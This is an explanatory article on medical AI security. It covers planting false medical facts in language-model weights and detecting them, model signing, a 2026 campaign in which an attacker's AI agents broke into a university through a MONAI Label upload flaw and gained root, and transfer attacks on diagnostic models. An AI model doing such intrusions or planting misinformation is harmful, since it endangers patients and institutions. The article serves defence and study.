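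Starting with a model already trained on chest X-rays reduces the loss in performance. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. With $\varepsilon$ at most 1, the average AUC fell by 17.8 points for models first trained on labelled everyday photographs, but by only 5.1 points for models first trained on other chest X-rays. However, the patients in those other X-rays were left unprotected. When the researchers protected them too, the average AUC was 77.2 percent instead of 82.1, which was still better than starting from everyday photographs.

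Developers also have to decide whether to protect each record or each patient. Protecting records is simpler and more common, but a patient with ten similar X-rays can still leave a clear trace. In their study of returning patients, Knolle and colleagues found many altered predictions even when they protected records at $\varepsilon = 1$. When they protected whole patients in one ECG dataset, they found at most two affected future records at any $\varepsilon$ they tried. However, they kept only one record per patient, which discarded useful data, so a better method would probably reduce accuracy less.

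Several studies in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues found that differential privacy widened gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. Patients from small groups may therefore benefit most from the protection but also lose the most accuracy. Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools.

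### False facts in an altered model

An attacker who changes a model's weights can affect everyone who uses the altered copy. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues demonstrated this on four open language models, including Meditron, a model trained on medical texts. They could make a model repeat a false medical statement of their choice by changing about 1.1 percent of its weights. They tested 1,025 such statements.

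The models also tended to give the false information when the researchers reworded the question. One described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. A general measure of language ability did not change, so a hospital running only standard tests could miss the alteration. When the researchers planted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama 3 changed 36 percent of its answers, though a changed answer was not necessarily wrong. All four models had fewer than 10 billion weights and are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current medical models.

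Han and colleagues describe how an altered copy can spread when research groups download it, train it further and upload the result for others to use. The new version may still contain the false facts. Zingg and colleagues also warn that an attacker could offer an altered model under its original name on a website that looks genuine.

Researchers have since become better at finding such changes. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a tool that identified the planted answer from the altered weights alone, without knowing which question it belonged to, in about 89 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. A second method removed the strongest patterns from the altered part of the weights, because the planted fact tends to be concentrated in those patterns. This restored the original answer in 94 percent of cases for the older GPT2-XL, but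 in only 80 percent for Llama 3 and about 63 percent for Qwen2.5, where about a quarter of the planted answers survived.

The main tests used general knowledge and a single planted fact per model, and an attacker could alter a model by a different method. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that detectors spotted some kinds of edit very accurately but did not generalise well. A hospital that still has the original weights can restore them, which is safer than trying to repair the altered ones.

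### Checksums and signatures

Checking a model file before using it is more reliable than searching its weights for false information. A checksum, or hash, is the kind of digital fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for medical images, and changing even one weight changes the checksum. If the developers publish the correct checksum, a user can compute the checksum of the downloaded file and compare the two. Han and colleagues proposed this for medical models, but Zingg and colleagues note that many users do not know about the check or do not routinely use it. The correct checksum must also come from a trusted source, because a fake download page can show a checksum that matches its fake file.

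A digital signature addresses that last problem. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that works with models of any format and size. NVIDIA uses the method for its model catalogue and explains that one signature covers a list of checksums for all the model's files, so a user can also detect a change to a settings file. *Case Study* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the method.

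A valid signature identifies only the signer and does not show that the model is accurate or free of planted facts. The signer may have been dishonest or may have started from an altered model. Users also cannot easily check the developer's account of the training by repeating it. Zingg and colleagues point out that retraining a large language model is expensive and will almost certainly produce different weights, even from the same data and code. A hospital that adapts a signed model changes its files, so it needs to sign its own version and keep a record of the original.

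### Why nobody can recall the copies

If researchers discover that a published model reveals information about patients in its training data, the developers can delete the download and train a safer version with differential privacy. Anyone who has the old weights can still test whether a patient's record was used to train them, even if the developers remove that patient from the next training set. Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls for vulnerable models, but the developers can't impose these on copies that other people already have.

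A website can remove an altered model, but the model remains on the computers of people who downloaded it and in any new models they built on it. Zingg and colleagues observe that language models have no established system for sending out corrections, and people who run them offline may never hear of an update.

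## Security flaws in the software around the model

Ordinary software has an established system for distributing fixes, which published models lack, but that system can be slow. On 8 September 2026, an attacker's AI agents began a campaign against universities in East Asia and broke into one through a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label. The first fixed version that users could install came out on 22 November, 75 days after the campaign began.

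Radiologists and researchers connect to MONAI Label from an image viewer, and its AI models help them outline structures on CT, MRI and microscope images to label them. The software can also train imaging models. The mistake was in the ordinary code that stores uploaded files, so the intruder did not need to fool the models or study their weights.

### A missing check and an optional login

Up to version 0.8.5, when someone uploaded a scan, MONAI Label added a name supplied by the sender to the path of its storage folder and saved the file there. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the software never checked that the resulting path was still inside that folder. A file name can include directions to a different folder, so an outsider could use one to write a file elsewhere on the machine.

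An attacker who can make a server write files may be able to replace the server's own program code, settings or list of trusted users, and so stop it from working or make it run code of their choice. The main limit is the account under which the server runs, since the server can write only where that account has permission. An intruder can do much less through a server with a restricted account than through one running as root, the administrator account that controls the whole machine.

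MONAI Label requires no login unless the person who runs it turns that feature on, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could send it a file and exploit the flaw. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), a security company's analysis, adds that a login would not have removed the flaw, because an account with permission to label images was enough to exploit it. A login would still have limited the possible attackers to the lab's annotators and anyone who stole one of their passwords.

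The default suits many labs at first, because a research group can start the server with a single command and colleagues can try it at once. The maintainers warn in the README that the server is not meant to be exposed to the internet. However, a setting that is safe on an isolated workstation becomes dangerous when somebody connects the machine to a wider network, and that person may not have read the README. Suriq notes that these servers often run on a group's own workstation or a rented cloud machine, where the university's IT department may not be installing updates.

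Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, asks who at a university last checked whether outsiders could reach such a tool, and why the developers ship it with the login off. The maintainers advised users to install version 0.8.6, enable the login, keep the server off untrusted networks and run it from a restricted account. The advice to enable the login suggests that it is still off by default in the new version.

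### What the agents did

Amazon's security staff learned of the campaign on 10 September, when they found a server running Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents look for ways into a network. The attacker had put this server on the internet without requiring a login, much as the university had apparently done with MONAI Label. Amazon could therefore read the attacker's prompts and settings and the agents' output.

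The human operator had given the agents a list of university addresses and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning a command line on a target machine. The agents chose their own methods, most of which failed. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes about 16 hours of attempts on a database at one university. The database accepted connections without a password, but the agents could not use it to take over the machine, even after 148 steps, by Constantin's count. They also tried and failed to get in through other services nearby.

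On another server, the agents tried to guess a login. They collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, lab websites and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, none of which worked.

MONAI Label was much easier to attack. The agents identified the software and mapped its interface, the set of requests it accepts from other programs. They found the upload feature and tested whether a file name could point outside the storage folder. About 11 minutes after they started mapping the interface, they could write files of their choice to the server.

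The agents gained full control of the machine only in a later session, when they used the same flaw to plant code that the server ran as root. Reed notes that one headline gave the impression they had full control earlier. Because the code ran as root, the university had almost certainly been running MONAI Label from the administrator account. The Hacker News points out that the same attack on another installation might give an intruder less access, depending on the permissions of the account running it.

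The agents never guessed a working password during the campaign, so a login on MONAI Label would probably have kept them out. But a missing login was not enough by itself to let them in, since the database without a password withstood their attacks for most of a day. They got in where the missing login exposed a programming mistake.

CJ Moses, head of security at Amazon's integrated security group, writes in the company's report that agents like these can finish an attack before many security teams have assessed an alert. Amazon recommends automatic responses to reliable alarms. Reed would automate only steps that staff can easily reverse, such as disconnecting a machine, and leave the others to a person. Disconnecting a research server that labels scans unnecessarily would lose a few hours of work, so automatic isolation seems reasonable there.

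### How certain the account is

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, but only moderate confidence that the attacker is linked to China. It bases the link on the attacker's use of Simplified Chinese, a clock set to China Standard Time, and the choice of universities that Amazon thinks would interest China. Reed gives more weight to the choice of targets because an attacker can easily fake a language and a clock setting, but the targets' value to China is Amazon's own judgement. Amazon has not named a group or established that a government was behind the campaign.

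The evidence for a second break-in is weaker. In a later session, the operator gave the agents a tunnel into the network of another university that ran the same software, and told them to attack other machines there. Somebody must already have had access to that network to set up the tunnel. Amazon believes the attacker got in through the same flaw but has not confirmed it. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) goes further than Amazon did and reports the second breach as fact.

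Almost everything known about the intrusion comes from Amazon. KBY Technologies' *Amazon*, a news analysis published the day after Amazon's report, found no independent examination of the attacker's server. The maintainers confirmed the flaw, and their advisory credits Amazon's disclosure account. That credit is the best evidence that the software was MONAI Label, since Amazon did not name it. The maintainers' confirmation supports Amazon's description of the flaw but provides little evidence about who exploited it.

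Other companies have seen Cairn in real attacks. Reed cites a report by the firm Gambit Security on a different operator, who wanted money and used Cairn and other tools against online retailers. That operator compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees and stole more than 600,000 payment card records from two of them. Google also found Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies, according to Greig. An operator can give the agents a long list of addresses to work through, so a laboratory can't assume that its server is too obscure to be attacked.

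Greig does not mention any stolen scans or altered models. With root access, the intruder could have copied any patient images stored on the server or replaced the weights of a model the laboratory was training. A laboratory that published such a model would be signing and distributing the intruder's version as its own.

### From the first attack to a fixed release

The public record gives these dates for the attack and the repair, all in 2026:

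| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The agents begin their campaign, which lasts about 48 hours |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attacker's Cairn server |
| 19 October | The maintainers merge a fix into the public code |
| 18 November | The maintainers publish an advisory |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report, and the entry for CVE-2026-133968 appears |
| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6, which contains the fix |
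| 23 November | The US government adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws |
| 25 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.8, which fixes two more critical flaws |
| 26 November | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

Greig reports that Amazon contacted the maintainers but gives no date. If the maintainers wrote the fix in response to Amazon's warning, as the credit in the advisory suggests, the warning came between 10 September and 19 October. They may have spent anywhere from less than a day to nearly six weeks on the fix. Amazon may also have needed time to work out from the agents' output which product they had attacked. The public dates therefore don't show which side was responsible for the delay before 19 October.

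The maintainers then took another 34 days to release the repaired code. A release needs testing and packaging, and the project did not issue them often, since version 0.8.5 dated from 2024. Still, the repair sounds small. According to The Hacker News, the new code keeps uploads inside an approved folder and rejects names that are empty or start with a dot.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the US catalogue, gave federal agencies three days to deal with the flaw. The deadline applied only to civilian federal agencies, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). Most hospitals and universities were not bound by it, although they are more likely than a government department to run a server for labelling scans.

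An agency could also meet the deadline and remain exposed. If it installed version 0.8.6 on 24 November, it fixed the flaw listed in the catalogue, but its server still had the two critical flaws that the maintainers fixed a day later in 0.8.8. Neither version would remove an intruder who had already got in, so a laboratory whose server had been open to the internet since September would also need to search it for planted files and unfamiliar accounts.

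It is unclear whether anyone besides this attacker used the flaw. The official description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), dates the exploitation from September 2026. But Reed noticed that CISA's assessment in the CVE record listed no exploitation, even though the agency had added the flaw to a catalogue reserved for exploited flaws. CISA did not explain whose attacks it had counted, and it may have relied only on Amazon's report.

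### A fix that attackers could read first

Merging a fix adds it to a project's main code, which anyone can read if the project is open. Most people install a release, a numbered package that often comes out soon after the merge. For MONAI Label, the release came more than a month after the merge, and there was no advisory for the first 30 days of that gap.

During that time, an attacker could have learned of the flaw from the repair itself. An experienced reader who sees a change that adds a check on where uploaded files end up can infer that earlier versions had no such check. Every release then available was an earlier version, so the reader would also know that practically every installed copy was vulnerable. A laboratory that relied on advisories and new releases would have had no warning.

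Maintainers of minor programs have long taken some comfort in knowing that few people read every change. This is becoming less reassuring, because Cairn's agents found the flaw in 11 minutes without a code change to point them to it, and an attacker could presumably have similar agents read each new change to thousands of public projects. There is no public evidence that anyone did this with MONAI Label. The first attacker did not need to, and a second might have left no record that Amazon could find.

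The four days after the advisory carried a different risk, because the flaw was public and users still had no repaired version to install. The maintainers described the flaw on 18 November, and Amazon's report brought it wide attention on 20 November. The Hacker News checked on 21 November and found that the newest package was still 0.8.5. Some readers would have had trouble learning this, because Greig had written that the maintainers had fixed the bug, which was true only of the public code, and KBY Technologies told its readers on 21 November to install "the fixed release", which did not yet exist.

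By then, users could at least block outside access with a firewall and turn on the login, as The Hacker News advised, and those with enough technical skill could install the repaired code directly from the project. These precautions would have worked as well in October, but nobody had told users that they needed them. A careful laboratory was therefore probably at greater risk during the month before the public warning, while one that did not follow security news was at greater risk during the four days after it.

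The maintainers could have avoided both gaps by preparing the release in private and publishing it together with the fix and the advisory. Failing that, a short notice on 19 October telling users to turn on the login and close the server to the internet would have protected them. It would have revealed little to attackers, since it would mostly have repeated the README.

### The same kind of mistake in the MONAI toolkit

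The MONAI toolkit, a separate program from MONAI Label, had already had two flaws of the same type. CVE-2025-58755, which became public in September 2025, allowed a compressed package to write files outside the folder where the toolkit was unpacking it. GitLab warns in its advisory database that a malicious package could carry login keys, overwrite a user's files or add something that runs when the computer starts. The CVE entry initially listed no fixed version, so toolkit users also went some time without a fix for a published flaw.

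CVE-2026-21851 followed in January 2026. It involved a routine that unpacked packages without the safety check that similar routines in the toolkit used. Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting monai package* (2026) credits the discovery to Yue (Knox) Liu and lists every version before 1.5.2 as affected, so the faulty routine was probably already in the toolkit when the maintainers repaired the first flaw. They would have had a good chance of finding it if they had searched the code for every place that unpacks a package.

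The same mistake appeared again in MONAI Label. According to Suriq, version 0.8.6 fixed a feature that unpacked uploaded archives without checking the names of the files inside, along with the flaw that Amazon reported. The fix came more than 14 months after the first toolkit flaw became public. Although the two programs share a parent project, the discovery in the toolkit had evidently not led to a thorough search of MONAI Label.

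A safe function protects a program only where programmers remember to use it. An automatic test that rejects any new code unpacking archives in another way would be more dependable. This test would be easy to write because there are only a few standard commands for unpacking archives. A similar test for the upload flaw would be harder to write, because the program built a file path from ordinary text and then saved a file, as programs do all the time.

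The severity scores differ more than the mistakes do. GitHub rated the 2025 flaw 8.8 and the January 2026 flaw 5.3. Vuln.today's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026) breaks down the lower score, which, unlike the higher one, assumes that the attack is difficult, that a victim has to take some action and that the attacker can alter files but not read them. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the later flaw is in a routine that handles only one private download source, which few people use. Yet an attacker who can place a file anywhere on a machine can often read its data too, whichever routine wrote the file. A hospital that installed only the updates for high-scoring flaws would have skipped the fix for the 2026 flaw.

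Both toolkit flaws are less exposed than the one in MONAI Label, which has a score of 9.8. To exploit them, an attacker must get a prepared package to the victim and have the toolkit unpack it, whereas with MONAI Label the attacker only needed to reach the server. Snyk listed an estimated 0.02 percent chance that anyone would exploit the January flaw in the near future.

### What public source code contributed

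According to KBY Technologies, the agents broke into the university by identifying the software as MONAI Label, mapping the running server's interface and testing one of its fields. They could have done all of this without reading the source code. The same steps would have let them into a closed-source commercial product that was missing the same check.

Public code may still have saved the agents some work. Once they had identified MONAI Label, they could have looked up its code in seconds, and the language models behind them may have learned parts of it in training. The code would have been most useful in the later session, when the agents had to find a way to make the server run what they had planted. But general knowledge of the programming language and a map of the interface might have been enough for that too. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence against publishing code.

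It also gives little support to the idea that public code becomes safe because many people can inspect it. The flawed version had been available since 2024, and anyone who read the upload code with security in mind had a fair chance of noticing the missing check. Either nobody noticed it, or whoever did failed to report it. Most people who use research software want to label scans, and few have the time or training to look for security flaws in it.

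Openness helped more with the repair. Amazon could search the project's public history for earlier reports or fixes, which is why it was highly confident that the flaw was new. Journalists could read the fix, explain what it changed and point out that no release contained it yet. People who maintain their own modified copies of MONAI Label could apply the fix without waiting for the official package.

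The January flaw in the toolkit better shows what outside readers can do. The advisory's main argument is that one routine lacked a check that its neighbours had, which would have been hard to notice for someone who could only use the finished program. The comparison also made the repair obvious. The fix proposed in OSV's *GHSA-9rg3-9pvr-6p27* calls the function that the neighbouring routines use.

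## Whether closing a model protects it

The attacks on COVID-Net needed its weights, but Hirano and colleagues saw two problems with withholding them. The developers had published COVID-Net because most medical AI systems were closed and other researchers could not study or extend them, and closing it would have created the same problem during a pandemic. The developers could instead have kept the weights on a server and let people send in X-rays and receive answers. That would have kept the model available to the public, but Hirano and colleagues thought attackers might still make it give wrong answers, either with patterns computed on other models or by studying its answers. They tested neither method in their paper, but concluded that developers need defences whether or not they withhold the weights.

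### How an attack transfers from a stand-in

An attacker who can't get the target's weights can use a stand-in as follows:

1. The attacker collects images like those the target was built for. Public datasets often suffice.
2. The attacker downloads a model for the same task or trains one, copying whatever is known about the target's design.
3. Using the stand-in's weights, the attacker computes a misleading change to an image, exactly as in a white-box attack.
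4. The attacker checks that the altered image misleads the stand-in. It is better to use several stand-ins, because a change that misleads all of them probably exploits something that other models share.
5. The attacker submits the altered image to the target.

This can work because models that learn the same task from similar images tend to have similar boundaries between classes. If an image lies ten small steps from the boundary in the stand-in and eleven steps from it in the target, a change that moves the image twelve steps in the right direction crosses both boundaries. If the target's boundary is much farther away or runs in another direction, the attack fails, and the attacker may not find out until the altered image is in use.

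### How similar the stand-in must be

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) measured how much an attacker gains from copying the target's design. They trained networks for three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, recognising 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and detecting the spread of breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. The datasets ranged from 88,702 to 327,680 images.

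The researchers used two common architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks started from random weights, and others were pre-trained, starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The researchers divided the training patients into two halves so that they could train a stand-in on either the same patients as the target or different ones.

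Their simulated attacker never queried the target. Each attack changed pixels by at most about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, the strongest setting they tried that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. When they shuffled the same changes randomly across the image, the models performed almost as well as before. The table gives the target's AUC:

| Target and stand-in | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
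|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained stand-in, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained stand-in, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Stand-in from random weights, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Target from random weights, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start, same architecture and patients | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
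| Random start, same architecture, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random start, different architecture and patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

In the eye task, an attack built on a pre-trained stand-in with the same architecture, using none of the target's weights, lowered the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. The target then ranked nearly every diseased eye as less suspicious than every healthy one. Pre-training helped the attacker most in this task, where it also improved accuracy on clean images the most. In the lymph node task, pre-training did not improve accuracy, and attacks between pre-trained networks were weaker than attacks between networks that started from random weights. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks resemble each other more when they keep more of what they learned from pre-training on the same photographs.

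Using different patients also weakened the attack, even though both halves of the data came from the same collection. A real attacker would often have images from another hospital, which might well weaken the attack further. For the X-rays and tissue images, using a different architecture reduced the damage more than using different patients did.

### Advice to hide the design

Bortsova and colleagues advised developers of systems for clinical use to withhold the architecture, the choice of starting weights and identifying details of the training data. They wanted developers to describe the evaluation methods and test data openly so that others could judge whether a system was safe. They also suggested unusual architectures and random starting weights, as long as these did not reduce accuracy much. They meant these measures to supplement explicit defences such as adversarial training.

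The same team put its code and all its trained models online. This is consistent with the advice, which covers only systems meant for clinical practice. Publication also lets others check the results or repeat the tests with newer attacks. But a manufacturer may later build a product on a research model, and the product's design will then have been public from the start.

Hiding a model's design helps only if an attacker would guess it wrong. Pre-training on ImageNet was already common in medical imaging, so an attacker would probably have tried it first. The attacker could also have computed the attack on several architectures at once, since only a few were popular.

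A truly unusual design would be harder to imitate, but it might diagnose patients less accurately. In the eye task, networks that started from random weights had an AUC of 0.86 instead of 0.94 on clean images, so the chance of ranking a diseased eye below a healthy one was 14 percent instead of 6. This lower accuracy would affect patients every day, even if nobody attacked the system. Withholding details of the patients and scanners in the training data also has a drawback, because a hospital needs those details to judge whether the model suits its own patients.

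### Transfer between newer models

Since 2021, developers have published large medical models that others build on, which gives attackers better stand-ins for models they cannot access. The pattern that Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, computed on the pathology model UNI2-h cut the accuracy of two other models, Virchow2 from 97.23 to 25.52 percent and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42 to 48.69 percent. When they computed the pattern on several models in turn, it affected the other models more broadly and evenly but did less damage to each model used to compute it.

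Wang and colleagues conclude that even proprietary systems authorised by the FDA can be compromised in this way, but they did not test any. The seven models they tested all came from the public website Hugging Face and were vision transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

The results apply directly to a closed product built on one of these public models. The attack disturbs the public model's features, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier that uses them. A company that keeps its classifier secret but runs it on an unmodified copy of UNI2-h would get almost no protection from that secrecy.

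Attacks transfer less reliably between different types of network. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which used everyday photographs, a basic attack computed on four convolutional networks, an older type, misled those four at least 99 percent of the time. It misled one vision transformer 32.2 percent of the time and another, Swin, 65.3 percent. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates on medical images, about 81 percent for most attacks and 92.3 percent when several stand-ins were combined. However, the researchers never trained their networks on the medical tasks, so the networks had no meaningful diagnoses to get wrong, and the rates are weak evidence about real diagnostic models.

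In the best available test on closed models, from April 2026, Ghosh and colleagues attacked six models that describe medical images in words. They used four public versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, as stand-ins. They changed only the background outside the diseased area, by up to 16 grey levels per pixel. They also tried to shift the model's attention from the diseased area to the altered background.

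GPT-4 then rated how far each model's findings had moved from its original ones, with low marks if the model started describing a different kind of scan. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are not error rates:

| Target | Weights | Chest X-ray | MRI | Mammogram | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | Open | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| QwenVL | Open | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Open, medical | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
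| MedVLM-R1 | Open, medical | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The two closed models resisted better than most of the open ones, but MedVLM-R1, whose weights are public, had the lowest scores on three of the four kinds of image. Secrecy can't explain these differences, because the attackers did not use the weights of any of the six targets. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the resistance of MedVLM-R1 and Gemini to their step-by-step reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the image-reading parts of InternVL and QwenVL are more similar to CLIP. An attacker who used MedVLM-R1's weights could probably do more damage to it than these scores suggest.

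There are other reasons for caution. The paper describes the changes as imperceptible, but medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 on average, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means no visible difference. With changes limited to 4 grey levels, Gemini's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33. The paper also labels two columns of its ultrasound results "predicted" without explaining the term. Still, in one case a model reported a possible brain tumour before the attack and a normal scan after it, so keeping weights private does not rule out such errors.

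### What each published part adds

A project can publish some parts of a model and keep others private. Zingg and colleagues examined these parts separately for language models, and much of their analysis also applies to diagnostic models.

Publishing the code helps defenders more than attackers, because people can read and repair it. Zingg and colleagues mention harmful scripts hidden in model packages on Hugging Face, which reviewers may spot when the scripts are public. Attackers can read the code too, although the agents that broke into MONAI Label could have done so without reading it. Zingg and colleagues also cite a comparison that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their security flaws.

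The weights are the most useful part for attackers, who can use them to compute an attack directly and test it offline until it works. Defenders can use them to measure how the model behaves under the strongest known attacks, and to adapt or harden it. A hospital that runs downloaded weights also knows that the model it tested is the one analyzing its scans, whereas the provider of a closed service can replace the model without notice. However, in tests on everyday photographs, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that images altered using models hardened by adversarial training misled other models more than images altered using ordinary ones. A developer who publishes hardened weights may therefore be giving attackers a better stand-in for developing attacks on other models.

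An attacker who has the training data can build a substitute model trained on the same patients, which made a clear difference in most of the comparisons by Bortsova and colleagues. The attacker can also use the data to find where a model is likely to be weak. In language models, attackers can look for languages that were rare in training, and in a diagnostic model they could look for rare diseases or scanners. Defenders can use the data to check whether test cases slipped into the training set and inflated the reported accuracy. They are less likely to find examples that someone planted to corrupt the model, since a few can be enough. Some projects publish only links to their data, and whoever controls the linked pages can change what later users download.

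An attacker can learn from the training recipe which starting weights and architecture to copy. If the recipe describes how the developers filtered their data, it also helps an attacker plant examples that pass the filter. Auditors can use the recipe to look for careless or manipulative steps, but they usually can't prove that the published weights came from it. Zingg and colleagues discuss a possible solution in which secure hardware signs a record of the training. So far it has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. Many diagnostic networks are small, so their developers might be able to use it before developers of large language models can.

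### The arguments for secrecy and openness

Keeping a model's weights secret makes an attack harder and less certain to succeed. Without the weights, an attacker has to find suitable images, choose or train a substitute model, and accept that an attack developed on it may not work on the target. Testing the attack means sending altered images to a live system, where someone may notice. Zingg and colleagues argue that openness currently favours attackers of language models, because an attacker can keep using one weakness while the developers have no easy and reliable way to remove it.

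Part of their argument does not apply to diagnostic models. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model will keep an old, vulnerable version, but a hospital has good reason to replace a diagnostic model with a safer one. Keeping the old version helps an attacker only if the hospital still uses it or the new one closely resembles it.

The main security argument for openness is that people other than the developer can look for weaknesses. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that testers can attack an open model with the same tools as a real adversary, which gives a more realistic result than probing a closed service. They wrote about powerful general-purpose models, and Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, has an interest in the conclusion because it releases open models. But research on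 medical models supports the point. Loughzali and colleagues needed the weights to design the attack that showed a promising defence for image tokenizers failed. Zingg and colleagues say that much of what is known about weaknesses in closed language models came from research on open ones.

Defenders of openness also borrow from cryptography the rule that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An attacker may steal the design or work it out, and users can replace a key far more easily than a whole system. This is a good reason not to rely on a secret architecture. But a diagnostic model, unlike a cipher, has no separate key. If it is safe only while its weights are secret, the weights are the key, and replacing them after a leak means training and validating a new model. No known defence allows a developer to publish the weights and be confident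 that white-box attacks will fail.

A developer can reasonably keep the weights of a clinical system private and still test it as if an attacker had them. The test shows how much the system's security depends on secrecy. If the system fails completely under a white-box attack, a hospital should not base important decisions on its answers without another check.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that openness adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing technology. Showing that someone can attack an open model does not measure this risk, because the same attacker might have succeeded by other means.

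Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The steps can be applied to the dishonest skin clinic that Finlayson and colleagues imagined:

1. Specify the threat. The clinic alters photographs of harmless moles so that an insurer's classifier reports melanoma and the insurer pays for their removal.
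2. Assess the risk without open models. The clinic could send a photograph of another patient's mole or falsify the bill.
3. Assess the existing defences. The insurer can audit claims or ask for a laboratory report on the tissue.
4. Find evidence of the added risk. Researchers can compare attacks that use the classifier's weights with attacks that use only a stand-in.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. A digital fingerprint made by the camera would expose an altered file whichever model the clinic had used to compute the change.
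6. State the uncertainties. It is unclear, for example, how many dishonest clinics would go to this trouble when simpler fraud works.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk of misusing open general-purpose models, for instance in cyberattacks. For medical images, some figures exist for the fourth step, but they conflict.

The pattern computed on UNI2-h reduced Virchow2's accuracy by about 72 percentage points, compared with 85 for UNI2-h itself, even though the researchers had not used Virchow2's weights. Keeping Virchow2 closed would therefore have done little to stop an attacker who had UNI2-h. In the study by Bortsova and colleagues, however, the AUC of a chest X-ray model that started from random weights fell only from 0.75 to 0.65 when the stand-in had a different architecture and different patients. Attackers with full access have reduced the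 performance of other medical classifiers almost to zero. The comparison is rough because the tasks and attacks differ, but publishing the weights of such a model would probably help an attacker a great deal.

Publishing a model therefore probably adds the most risk when no similar model is public. This added risk falls as other projects release similar models, and a developer who uses a public foundation model has already given up much of the protection that secrecy could provide.

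### Forms of restricted release

Developers can also choose a level of access between a free download and complete secrecy. Tse and colleagues note that developers can release a closed model later but can't undo a release, which is a reason to start with restrictions when the risk is unclear.

A gated download requires users to give their names and accept terms before they receive the weights. This deters some casual misuse, but it doesn't stop technical attacks, since anyone willing to lie can get the weights and work on them offline. The list of users may be more useful than the gate, because developers who discover a problem can write to everyone on it, which most open projects can't do.

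Credentialed access goes further and requires proof of identity or of a research position. Medical researchers are used to such checks. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, used some patient data that only credentialed users can obtain. The checks keep out most anonymous attackers and make others easier to trace. They are less effective against fraud because people who manipulate images for money may already work in health care, as Bortsova and colleagues point out. If one approved user shares the file, the protection is permanently lost. The checks also do not stop an attacker who uses a different model as a stand-in.

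Developers can instead give access only to auditors, which Zingg and colleagues suggest for countries where a model must be approved before use. Auditors can then test the model with its full weights, and outsiders cannot use the weights to compute attacks. However, the public has to trust the auditors, and far fewer people look for weaknesses.

A delayed release blocks white-box attacks until the publication date and gives the developers time to test and harden the model. For COVID-Net, a delay of several months would have defeated much of the purpose of releasing it. Some developers might publish the old version of a model once hospitals have moved to a new one. This is risky if both versions have the same architecture, starting weights and training patients, because attackers can then use the old one as an excellent substitute for the new one when designing attacks. In the eye task, the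 AUC fell to 0.00 under these conditions.

Query-only access, the option that Hirano and colleagues discussed, prevents outsiders from using the model's weights to compute attacks or distributing altered copies of the model, unless someone steals the weights. The provider can also correct the model for everyone at once, which suits clinics without technical staff. But hospitals have to send patient images to the provider and can't adapt the model themselves. Attacks that transfer from a substitute model or use the service's answers to queries also still work.

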